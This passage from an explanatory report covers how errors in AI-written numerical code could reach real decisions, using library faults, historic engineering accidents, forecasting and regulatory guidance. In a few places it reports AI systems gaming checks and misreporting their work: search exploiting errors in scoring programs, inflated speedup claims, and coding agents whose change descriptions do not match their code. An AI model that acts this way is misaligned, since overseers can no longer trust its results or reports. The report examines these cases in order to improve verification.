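The other two gaps are smaller in linear algebra but still exist. The competition's loose tolerance for large matrices left a requirement gap for anyone who needs more correct digits than it requires. The undocumented rounding in AI chips creates a model gap, because a proof has to assume rounding rules that the chip may not follow.

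## How unchecked results reach consequential decisions

A wrong number does no harm until somebody acts on it. Before then, it usually passes through other programs and people, and somebody may notice the error. For example, a maintainer may reject a faulty change, or an engineer may see that a computed result differs from a rough estimate. AI systems have made code, designs and forecasts much faster to produce, but many of these checks still take people's time.

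### A fault in a shared library

LAPACK is a free library for solving linear equations and computing eigenvalues. Many people use it without knowing it, because it runs inside other software. AIMdyn (2023), a company that has contributed code to LAPACK, lists MATLAB, Python, Octave and R among the tools that rely on it. A fault in one routine can therefore affect an economist's regression in R and an engineer's vibration analysis in MATLAB.

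Faults and repairs also spread when software projects copy code from one another. LAPACK version 3.12.1 is dated January 8, 2025 (LAPACK, 2025), and by early March the R Project had copied the new code into R's own source (R Project, 2025). Projects that copy updates less often keep old faults for longer.

OpenBLAS, another widely used library, copies LAPACK's C interface, including a safety check that looks for NaNs in a matrix before a calculation starts. In June 2026 the check crashed on a matrix of order 47,000, which takes up about 18 gigabytes. changangela (2026) explained in *Fix 32-bit integer overflow in LAPACKE nancheck index arithmetic* that the check calculated positions in the matrix with 32-bit integers, which overflow once the order reaches 46,341. Worse, for some types of data the old code reported no NaN where there was one. LAPACK's own copy had the same fault. Somebody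 had already repaired several of the routines that do this check but missed the rest.

### The Patriot missile's clock

An incomplete repair also contributed to the best-known rounding accident. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official inquiry by the US Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, traced the failure to the way the system's computer calculated time.

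The Patriot's computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as 1/3 does in decimal. The computer kept only 24 bits, which made its value for 0.1 too small by about 0.000000095. It had been running for over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so its calculated time was off by about 0.34 seconds. The system used this time to predict where the radar should look next. With the target moving at about 2,000 meters per second, the error shifted the search area by 687 meters, and the radar found nothing there.

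The prediction depends on the time between two radar detections. If both times had the same relative error, a gap of one second would be wrong by only a millionth of a second, and the search area would shift by only 2 millimeters. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), by the numerical analyst Robert Skeel, explains why the actual shift was much larger. Programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to some parts of the software but not others, so the program subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the whole accumulated error remained.

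A test as long as the battery's actual run would have exposed the problem, but according to GAO, the Army had not expected to run a Patriot continuously for long periods. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the search area had shifted noticeably after only eight hours. The Army released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock, but nobody at Dhahran knew this was necessary. The new software arrived on February 26, the day after the attack.

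A correct repair to a shared library protects only the programs that receive it. If AI systems find and repair faults faster, projects that copied the old code will have more repairs to track.

### Changes to LAPACK prepared with AI

Maintainers of a shared library normally read and test a change before accepting it, and changes prepared with AI now go through the same process. Fountoulakis and colleagues list two such changes that the LAPACK project merged into its source code on October 19, 2026. Both came from R. M. Larsen, whose descriptions disclose the use of Anthropic's Claude Code.

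The first change prevents an overflow when LAPACK inverts certain 2-by-2 blocks. For a block with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the textbook formula divides by ac − b². For example, if a and c are 0 and b is 10²⁰⁰, the inverse contains 10⁻²⁰⁰, which double precision can hold. But b² is 10⁴⁰⁰, which is too large, so the computer stores infinity, divides by it, and returns 0. This answer is finite and looks plausible, but all of its digits are wrong.

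The second change stops two eigenvalue routines from using part of the caller's array as scratch space. The proposal was open for 39 days before the merge. Larsen used OpenAI's Codex for review and for later repairs to the tests. A second company's AI system may catch mistakes that the first one missed, though the two can also share a misunderstanding. Fountoulakis and colleagues do not record how closely a person read either change. Most users will receive the merged changes only when the tools they use adopt a later version of LAPACK.

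The OpenBLAS repair, which lists Claude Fable 5 as a co-author, took less than a day from proposal to merge. A review this fast can be reasonable. The change was small, and its description included test results showing that the old and new code agreed on 1,907 small cases and that the new code found a NaN planted at the far end of each large test. A maintainer could judge this evidence without working through every line, but a new solver would need much more evidence.

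Reviewers have less time to check each proposal when there are more of them. A volunteer with five hours a week for reviewing could spend half an hour on each of ten proposals, but only seven and a half minutes on each of forty. PROJ, a library that converts map coordinates, says in its *AI/LLM tool policy* that the new tools shift effort "from the implementor to the reviewer", and it asks contributors not to waste its maintainers' time.

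Reviewers also may not know which code came from an AI system. In February 2026, Cournapeau asked in *Current policy on AI-generated code in NumPy* whether NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, had any rule about such code. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, began asking contributors to disclose their use of AI. According to a participant in *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy*, most contributors then wrote some kind of statement, but understating the use of AI seemed common.

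Projects do reject or delay some poor proposals. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) covers 23,247 changes proposed by five AI agents. Projects accepted fewer of the changes whose descriptions didn't match the code, and took longer to merge those they did accept. Reviewers may be noticing the mismatch, but agents may also describe their work badly when the code is bad, in which case reviewers may be reacting to the code.

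### A simulation behind a design

When an engineer uses a simulation to decide how thick a wall should be, an error in the simulation can make the wall too weak. This happened with Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform. On August 23, 1991, its builders were lowering its hollow concrete base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for attaching the deck. A wall cracked, water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million.

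Investigators at the Norwegian research organization SINTEF traced the failure largely to a finite element analysis. The method itself was adequate, but the mesh was too crude where the walls of neighboring cells meet. The resulting discretization error caused the analysis to underestimate the shear stress there (the stress that makes one part of a wall slide past another) by 47%. The designers therefore made the walls too weak, and the steel reinforcement at the joints was also badly arranged. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted that the base would fail at a depth of 62 meters, close to the actual depth of about 65.

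A refinement test on that part of the mesh or a short hand calculation would probably have revealed the error. Suppose a wall spans 4 meters and has to hold back water 65 meters deep. The pressure is about 650 kilopascals, so every meter of the wall's height pushes on each support with about 1.3 million newtons, roughly the weight of 130 tonnes. An analysis that was 47% too low would give about 70 tonnes. No one made such a comparison in time to save the platform. According to *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 1997), the engineers designed the replacement platform's base with hand calculations and finished before the new computer results were ready.

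Designers also add safety margins, but these can be too small to cover a numerical error. If a program reports 53% of the true stress and the designer multiplies that figure by a safety factor of 1.5, the wall is strong enough for only about 80% of the real load.

Faster production can also use up the margin in a less obvious way. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 equally strong designs, and the simulated stress for each has a random error of typically 10%. A company that picks the design with the lowest simulated stress will on average pick one whose stress is underestimated by about 25%. The simulation is no less accurate than before, but the company has selected its largest underestimate. AlphaEvolve's search similarly selected for errors in its scoring programs. An engineer can guard against this by reanalyzing the chosen design with a finer mesh and a different method.

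A program can misuse a good library, so the library's quality does not remove the danger. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (2026) concerns AI-written code that relies on PETSc, a large library of solvers for scientific computing. It treats passing tests as "necessary but not sufficient" and also assesses whether the code uses the library as an expert would. An engineering firm that knows only that a report's results were computed with a trusted library has no assurance about the code that called it.

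### A forecast behind a policy

Health agencies use forecasts of hospital admissions to plan beds and staff. In the United States, dozens of teams send weekly COVID-19 forecasts to a hub that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) coordinates. The hub combines them into one ensemble forecast, which has usually been more accurate than most of the individual forecasts.

Google tested whether an AI system could write better forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model repeatedly rewrites a program while a search procedure decides which versions to develop further. For each week of the 2024–25 season, the system chose a model using data from the preceding six weeks. Its forecasts averaged a score of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble (lower is better).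 In further experiments, the system produced 14 models that beat the ensemble.

The score, where lower is better, penalizes false confidence as well as inaccuracy. Suppose a team forecasts an 80% chance that admissions will be between 100 and 200. The standard score for an 80% range is its width, plus ten times the distance to the true number if that number falls outside it. If 150 patients are admitted, the team scores 100, while a bolder team that forecast 140 to 160 scores 20. But if 230 are admitted, the cautious team scores 400 and the bolder one 720. An average over many weeks and states therefore shows whether a model's stated uncertainty is realistic.

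This is a better review than most AI-written code gets, but Google produced these forecasts after the season, so no hospital depended on them. A retrospective test can overstate a forecasting model's accuracy if the language model learned about the season from its training data, or if the admission figures were later corrected. The stronger test is to submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as the hub's teams do every week.

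Comparing forecasts with outcomes normally stops a bad forecasting model, but a fast search through many models can weaken this check. As with repeated submissions to the GPU competition, some candidates pass by luck. If 1,000 worthless models each have even odds of beating the ensemble in any given week, about 16 will beat it six weeks in a row. Six weeks of rising admissions also reveal little about how a model will perform when admissions start to fall. The ensemble is another safeguard, because different teams' errors partly cancel out. If many teams ask the same AI system to write their models, the errors may be similar and cancel out less.

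Weather services already issue official AI forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its AI model, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its own AI models that December. These are neural networks trained on past weather, so a reviewer can't check a forecast by reading equations in the code. Both agencies instead compared the models with observations and with their conventional forecasts before adopting them, and both still run the conventional models alongside them. NOAA reported at launch that its main AI model gave better forecasts of tropical storms' paths but worse forecasts of their strength.

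Weather forecasts are unusually easy to check because they can be compared with the actual weather within days. But a model's average accuracy over ordinary days can hide failures on the few days that matter most. In *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that a leading conventional model forecast record heat, cold and wind more accurately than the AI models they tested. An emergency manager deciding whether to order an evacuation therefore needs to know how accurate a model is in extreme weather.

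The same caution applies to risk maps. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve helped improve Google's predictions of natural disaster risk by 5% overall, across 20 categories such as wildfires, floods and tornadoes. That overall figure could hide a decline in one category. If nineteen categories improved by 6% and one got worse by 14%, the average gain would still be 5%, but a town exposed to that hazard would have worse predictions.

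### A chain of AI agents

AI agents increasingly pass results to one another. One agent might estimate the heaviest rainfall at a building site, a second might choose a drain, and a third might work out the cost. Suppose the first estimate is 40 millimeters an hour, give or take 25%. If the first agent passes along only the 40, the final document may give a cost of $1,284,600, to five significant digits, without mentioning the 25% uncertainty in the rainfall estimate.

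In an office, each person who receives a figure has a chance to find it odd and ask where it came from. Agents can do this too, but their checks are less independent than they appear. Suppose four agents in a row each catch 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only about one error in 600 gets past all four. But if half of the errors each agent misses are ones that all of them miss, for example because they all read a document with a wrong unit, one error in ten gets through, and adding a fifth agent would hardly change that.

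Ariane 5 failed through a chain of this kind, in which machines accepted each other's output. On its first flight, on June 4, 1996, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. It was carrying four research satellites, and estimates usually put the loss at about $370 million.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the unit that measures the rocket's position and motion. The unit's software came from Ariane 4 and converted a 64-bit floating-point number, related to horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The software had no protection for this conversion, so the unit shut down.

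The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way 72 milliseconds earlier. After the primary unit failed, it sent a diagnostic message to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side. The calculation that caused both units to fail served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff.

The developers had looked at seven conversions that could overflow. They protected four and left three unprotected to save computing time, because they believed those values could never get too large. That was true for Ariane 4, but nobody had put Ariane 5's flight path into the unit's requirements. Full simulations of the flight used simulated outputs in place of the real unit. A test with the real unit and the new flight path would have exposed the fault.

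In *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK*, Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues (2022) consider such exceptions unavoidable in many cases, especially when people use software on inputs that its developers did not foresee. The next program in the chain therefore has to recognize error signals. Many data files, for example, mark a missing temperature as −999. If a program averages three readings and one is −999, the result is absurd and somebody will notice. But among 10,000 readings around 20 degrees, a single −999 lowers the average by only 0.1 degrees, so an agent that receives this average from another agent has no reason to doubt it.

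### How much harm has been documented

Errors in AI-written text have embarrassed companies and caused some financial loss. In January 2023 the news site CNET had to correct an AI-written article that said $10,000 saved at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed that the report cited works that do not exist. Deloitte had used a language model in preparing the report, and the mistakes were in its sources rather than its calculations.

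A wrong figure in an article is usually easier to contain than a faulty algorithm. Anyone can recompute the interest on $10,000, for example, and the publisher can correct the article. A faulty algorithm can give right answers for months before failing on an unusual input, and every program that uses it has the same fault.

There is very little public evidence of harm from faulty AI-written numerical code. The best-documented failures come from audits and experiments, such as the audit of kernels from the GPU competition. Fountoulakis and colleagues base their warning on that audit, not on an accident. Sakana's inflated speedups reached the public, but an outside user exposed them within days, and the main damage was to the company's reputation. None of these cases involved losses like those from the Patriot, Sleipner A or Ariane 5 failures.

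The small number of documented failures is only weak evidence that AI-generated code is safe. Much of the code is new, and a structure may stand for years before it bears the load that its designers miscalculated. Companies rarely have to disclose numerical errors, and contributors who understate their use of AI make errors harder to trace to their source. The causes of the Patriot and Ariane 5 failures became known because the accidents were too large to ignore and official investigators had access to the software.

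### Old faults in human code

People wrote and reviewed the software in all three of these accidents. Expert libraries have faults as well. LAPACK's public list of errors, which includes *bug 159 DSTEMR*, contains many that users found after release. In one case from December 2015, a developer removed an "unnecessary work array allocation" on the day a user reported it. According to a note added to the entry, this code had been the fix for an earlier bug.

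Some faults go uncaught because the standard error bound permits them. In *bdsdc*, jschueller proposes replacing a LAPACK method for finding singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions. On some matrices, the method gives singular values that are wrong by 18 orders of magnitude. The standard error bound is proportional to the largest singular value. If the values range from 1 to 10³⁶, the bound in double precision allows an error of about 10²⁰ in each, so the smallest could be wrong by 20 orders of magnitude and still pass. The bound is adequate for anyone who needs only the large values, but it can lead those who need the small ones to accept wrong results, even from one of the most carefully reviewed libraries in the field.

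AI systems can help remove some of these old faults. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries exposed some of them, and Larsen's first change removes an overflow from human-written LAPACK routines. Cournapeau was stuck on a bug while writing a new eigenvalue solver until an AI system found it by running the code on different examples. Such help is also fairly easy to verify, because once someone has an input on which the old code fails, anyone can run both versions on it and see whether the repair works. Showing that the repair has broken nothing else takes further tests.

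## Deciding how much checking a use requires

The same AI-written program could deserve a five-minute check or a five-month one, depending on what someone will do with its output. A shop that uses it to predict next week's umbrella sales can correct a mistake the week after, but a workshop that uses it to size a steel arm above people's heads cannot. Four questions help to match the check to the use:

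1. What decision depends on the number? Write down the decision and the value at which it would change. If an arm is acceptable below 200 megapascals (MPa) of stress and the program reports 100, an error of 20% changes nothing. If it reports 195, an error of 3% could.
2. How much harm could a wrong figure do? Count everyone who will rely on it, because a fault in a shared routine repeats in every program that calls it.
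3. Would the error show before it did harm? A bad weather forecast is obvious within days, but the Sleipner platform's designers learned of their error when a wall cracked.
4. Which check would rule out the errors that matter?

*Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug makers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), separates the consequence of a wrong decision from the model's influence on that decision. In one example, an AI model alone determines which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Consequence and influence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume would still be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch, so the model has little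 influence and the FDA rates the risk as medium. Adding independent evidence can therefore be an easier way to reduce risk than improving the model.

A rough calculation can show whether a check is worth its price. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI-written ordering program contains a serious mistake, that staff would notice half of such mistakes in time, and that an unnoticed one would cost $200,000. The expected loss is $5,000. A second program that costs $2,000 and catches 80% of mistakes is worth buying because it would save $4,000 on average. A $10,000 proof that the program is correct would cost more than the expected loss. But if 100 companies use the same program, their combined expected loss is $500,000, and the proof is worth buying.

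The 5% is a guess, so it makes sense to try other values. At 1%, the second program would save only $800 and would not be worth buying. If people could be hurt, the calculation is a poor guide, and the user should set a required level of safety before looking at prices.

### What each check provides

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A failure proves that the program violates its requirement; n random passes in a row limit the failure rate to about 3/n, with 95% confidence | Rare inputs, and kinds of input that nobody tested | Computing time, plus the work of writing good tests |
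| An independent program | Two programs agree on the cases compared | Mistakes that both share, such as a misread load | A second person's time, and sometimes a software license |
| A certified answer | This answer is within a stated distance of the exact solution | Other inputs | About six times as many multiplications as solving, for a typical system of linear equations; some problems have no practical certificate |
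| A formal proof | The program meets its specification on every permitted input | Errors in the specification, and anything the proof assumes about the compiler or chip | From about $100 in AI use for one database specification to months of AI use for a textbook, plus people's time to write and review specifications |

None of the four shows that the equations describe the real object. That takes measurements.

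For a single decision, an independent program or a certified answer is usually the best choice, because a proof covering all other inputs is unnecessary. A program that will run unattended on unseen inputs needs more checking. It can be proved correct, or each answer can be certified as the program produces it, with a switch to a slower, trusted method whenever the check fails. The second option protects users even if the fast program has faults, provided that the checker is sound and the delay is acceptable.

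Testing alone is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, but the results apply only to conditions like those tested. Demmel and colleagues, for example, expect their accuracy grades to hold only for the matrix sizes and hardware that were tested.

### The price of formalization

The best cost figures for formal proofs in numerical analysis come from VSCL, the Lean library of error bounds. Fountoulakis and colleagues report that formalizing material from one book takes months of sustained AI use. They paid $1,200 a month for six $200 subscriptions. Subscriptions have usage limits, so larger jobs have to use the API, where the provider charges per token. One 13-hour run cost about $1,300. At that rate, a month of continuous work would cost about $70,000.

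The gap between $1,200 and $70,000 makes budgeting difficult. Fountoulakis and colleagues warn that providers may not keep subscriptions this cheap, and a project that relies on them could then cost closer to $70,000.

Cheaper models may reduce the cost of formalization. Fountoulakis and colleagues gave two models the introduction and first chapter of a probability textbook to formalize. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights are public, cost $4.24 and took 3 hours 50 minutes. GPT-6.1 Sol took 1 hour 32 minutes and would have cost about $26.68 at API prices. But DeepSeek left unproved one claim that GPT-6.1 Sol proved after someone clarified it, and the two runs also differed in workflow and amount of human help. Neither figure includes the human work of preparing the task or auditing the result.

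A company with one part to design should not pay for a formal library. The expense is much easier to justify for the maintainers of a routine that thousands of programs use, especially since later proofs can reuse the library's theorems.

### A worked case: an arm for a hoist

In an invented example, a workshop wants to bolt a solid steel arm to a column and hang a hoist from its end. The arm is 500 mm long, 100 mm high and 50 mm wide. A coding agent has written a finite element program, which computes a peak stress of 166 MPa at the rounded corner where the arm meets its mounting plate. The steel begins to deform permanently at 350 MPa.

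The workshop is deciding whether to build and use the arm. If the stress is much higher than reported, a falling load could kill someone. An overstressed arm can look sound until it bends or breaks, so the workshop can't count on noticing the error in normal use. It needs strong evidence that the reported stress is correct, and some of that evidence should come from outside the program.

The requirement might read: "With a force of 20 kilonewtons (roughly the weight of two tonnes) at the end of the arm, including an allowance for jerks, the peak stress must not exceed 200 MPa after allowing for errors in the calculation, load and dimensions. The calculation may be wrong by at most 5%." This covers a single lift. Repeated lifting can crack steel at lower stresses, so the workshop also needs a requirement for the number of lifts.

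The first check takes a few minutes. At a point 100 mm from the plate, the load acts 0.4 meters away, which gives a bending moment of 8,000 newton-meters. For a rectangular arm, the bending stress is 6 times the moment divided by the width times the height squared:

6 × 8,000 / (0.05 × 0.1²) = 96 million pascals, or 96 MPa

If the program gives 97 MPa there, it probably has the right load, units and dimensions. The simple formula does not cover the rounded corner, so the peak needs other checks.

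| Check | Result | Stop if | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation 100 mm from the plate | 96 MPa by hand, 97 from the program | The two differ by more than 5% | The calculation and the drawing |
| Manufactured solutions on distorted meshes | The error shrinks at the expected rate | It shrinks too slowly or levels off | Test code, meshes and errors |
| Three meshes of the real arm, each twice as fine as the last | Peaks of 150, 162 and 166 MPa | The changes do not shrink, or the peak with all allowances exceeds 200 MPa | Input files and full output |
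| An established program, set up by another engineer from the drawing | 169 MPa | It differs from the first program by more than 5% | Both models and the software versions |
| Load test at 25 kilonewtons, with nobody underneath | The steel stretches by 0.059%; the prediction was 0.060% | The difference exceeds 10%, or the arm does not spring back | Gauge readings, calibration and date |

In the mesh test, the stress rises by 12 MPa and then by 4 MPa, a third as much. If this pattern continues, the remaining changes add up to 2 MPa, for a final value of 168 MPa. Because that is only an estimate, the engineer allows for 6 MPa of further change instead of 2 and uses 172 MPa. Adding 5% for the load and 3% for the dimensions raises this to 186 MPa, which is still below 200 MPa.

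The mesh test would also catch a common modeling mistake. If the agent had drawn the corner as a sharp right angle, the theoretical stress there would be infinite. Halving the mesh size would eventually raise the computed peak by about 37% each time, giving a series such as 150, 206 and 282 MPa. The peak would keep rising however fine the mesh became, so the engineer would have to correct the shape.

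The load test checks the equations as well as the program. At 25 kilonewtons, the predicted stress 100 mm from the plate is 120 MPa. Dividing that by the stiffness of steel, about 200,000 MPa, gives a predicted stretch of 0.06%. A gauge at that point would reveal a wrong load path or a loose mounting but does not measure the peak stress at the corner, so the test cannot replace the mesh test or the second program.

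Certifying the solution of the program's linear equations would add little here. It could prove that the computed displacements are very close to the exact solution of those equations, but the mesh introduces an error of about 1%, so the arm's safety does not depend on the last digits of the displacements. A certificate would be more useful if the two programs disagreed and the engineer suspected ill-conditioning.

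A failed check should stop the use of the arm until someone finds the cause. Adjusting the program until it passes would turn the check into another target for the agent to optimize. Any later change to the program, drawing or load also requires repeating the checks it could affect. The file should therefore identify the exact program version, inputs, software environment and hardware, much like the "certificate of trust" that Fountoulakis and colleagues propose for numerical kernels.

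### What current rules require

Of the main US rules for such work, only FDA's draft guidance is specifically about AI, and it concerns AI models in use. The others apply to models or software regardless of who wrote them. None of these rules has a separate standard for code written by AI.

In the draft, FDA recommends that a company take seven steps: define the question, define the model's exact role (its "context of use"), assess the risk, plan how to show that the model is credible, carry out the plan, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate. Riskier models need stricter accuracy criteria and fuller documentation. The draft covers AI models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery or tasks such as drafting a submission. It does not obviously cover an ordinary dose calculation programmed by an AI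 system, and FDA encourages companies to ask early if they are unsure.

FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026, and its recommendations would not be binding even if finalized. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had left, which raised doubts about how quickly its AI plans would advance. On a page updated in November, which now calls AI "super intelligence", FDA (2026) describes advancing a regulatory framework as a key priority.

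A simulation written by AI fits better under older, final guidance. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) applies to models based on physics or other first principles, such as a finite element analysis of a heart valve, whether a person or an AI system wrote the code.

Much of FDA's approach comes from V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the engineering society ASME for physics-based models of medical devices. Pathmanathan (2024) summarizes its main terms in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*. Credibility is trust in a model's predictions, based on all the available evidence, and always for a particular context of use. Verification means checking for both coding mistakes and numerical error, so the refinement tests for the hoist arm would count as evidence. The draft for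 AI models borrows the standard's ideas about the question, context of use and risk, but a neural network has no mesh to refine, so it needs different evidence.

The best-known guidance on model risk for banks is SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. Its definition of a model is broad enough to include both a neural network that predicts defaults and a conventional pricing program that an AI system wrote. The regulators expected "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough knowledge, independence and authority to force changes. Such a review is impossible if nobody at the bank understands the program. The regulators also expected banks to monitor models in use and compare their predictions with outcomes. Banks should check their regulator's current text before relying on the 2011 version.

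Aviation has the most detailed requirements for code. DO-178C, the 2011 standard that regulators accept for airborne software, has five levels based on how a software failure could affect safety, from no effect to catastrophic. Developers must trace the code back to requirements and show how thoroughly their tests exercise it. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For an alarm that sounds when the pressure is high and the pump is on, this takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true.

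Such a rule would have required the GPU competitors to test their kernels' special shortcuts, but it would not have shown that each shortcut is accurate for every matrix that triggers it. A proof could show this. A supplement called DO-333 lets developers use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests if the method is sound and they justify its assumptions. They must still run some tests on the target hardware.

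DO-178C's rule for tools can also be applied to coding agents. Developers must qualify a tool if they use it to skip or automate a required step without checking its output. They do not have to qualify an agent if they put all its code through the normal reviews and tests, but the number of available reviewers then limits how much AI-written code they can use.

### Where to spend people's time

Krentsel and colleagues expect this limit to apply to software in general. They argue that AI agents have made it cheap to write and revise programs, but that human judgment and realistic evaluation remain scarce. Closing the requirement gap takes judgment from people with the authority to decide what the software should do, such as the engineer responsible for the hoist, and a company can't get more of that engineer's time by buying computing power. Realistic evaluation narrows the model gap but is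 often slow and expensive.

They would therefore have agents sort routine problems, analyze logs and do preliminary reviews. People would settle ambiguous requirements, judge surprising results and approve releases. An agent should ask a person to decide when two reasonable readings of a requirement lead to different behavior, or when a case is unlike those people have already decided. For example, an agent that has handled thousands of refunds under $100 should ask about the first one over $1,000.

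The hoist arm shows why this is a good use of an engineer's time. If the request had given the load only as 20 kilonewtons, the agent should have asked whether that included jerks. A suddenly applied load can briefly double the stress, from 166 to 332 MPa, so the engineer's short answer could matter more than a day spent reading the code.

To reduce the amount of realistic evaluation needed, Krentsel and colleagues suggest starting with quick checks and using slow ones only on the candidates that pass. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 arm designs, and a coarse simulation takes a minute while a fine one takes an hour. Running the fine simulation on every design would take 1,000 hours. Running the coarse one on all of them and the fine one on the best 20 would take about 37. The fine simulation can still catch a weakness that the coarse one misses, but a good design that does poorly in the coarse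 simulation is discarded. The quick check therefore has to predict the slow one's results reasonably well, and Krentsel and colleagues regard ensuring this as an open problem.

They also want checking to continue after release. A new program might first run on copies of real requests without affecting anyone, then serve a small group, and reach more users as evidence accumulates. Monitoring should cover the assumptions behind the earlier checks as well as the results. A program that runs correctly on a GPU can fail after a driver update leaves it less memory. On the hoist, a sensor could stop any lift that exceeds 20 kilonewtons. The team should choose a response to each alarm in advance, such as returning to the previous version. After a failure, it should also correct the requirement or test that let the fault through.

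Monitoring has weaknesses, some of which Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent writes monitors from an incomplete requirement, they will miss whatever the requirement omits, so people should review the monitors and add independent measurements. Operators who handle only rare emergencies may also lose the skills they need, because automation has removed their routine practice.

They argue for their prediction of what will be scarce and propose a research agenda, but they don't measure how teams spend their time. Swamy's experience supports the prediction, since most of the human work on those verified algorithms went into strengthening specifications. The argument is weaker for matrix routines, where people already agree on what the right answer is and realistic test inputs are easy to generate.

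Monitoring is most valuable when mistakes start small and are easy to reverse. For example, a company can restore yesterday's version of a pricing program and refund its customers. When the first failure could be fatal, as when a hospital gives a patient a dose it cannot take back, most of the checking has to happen before anyone relies on the result.
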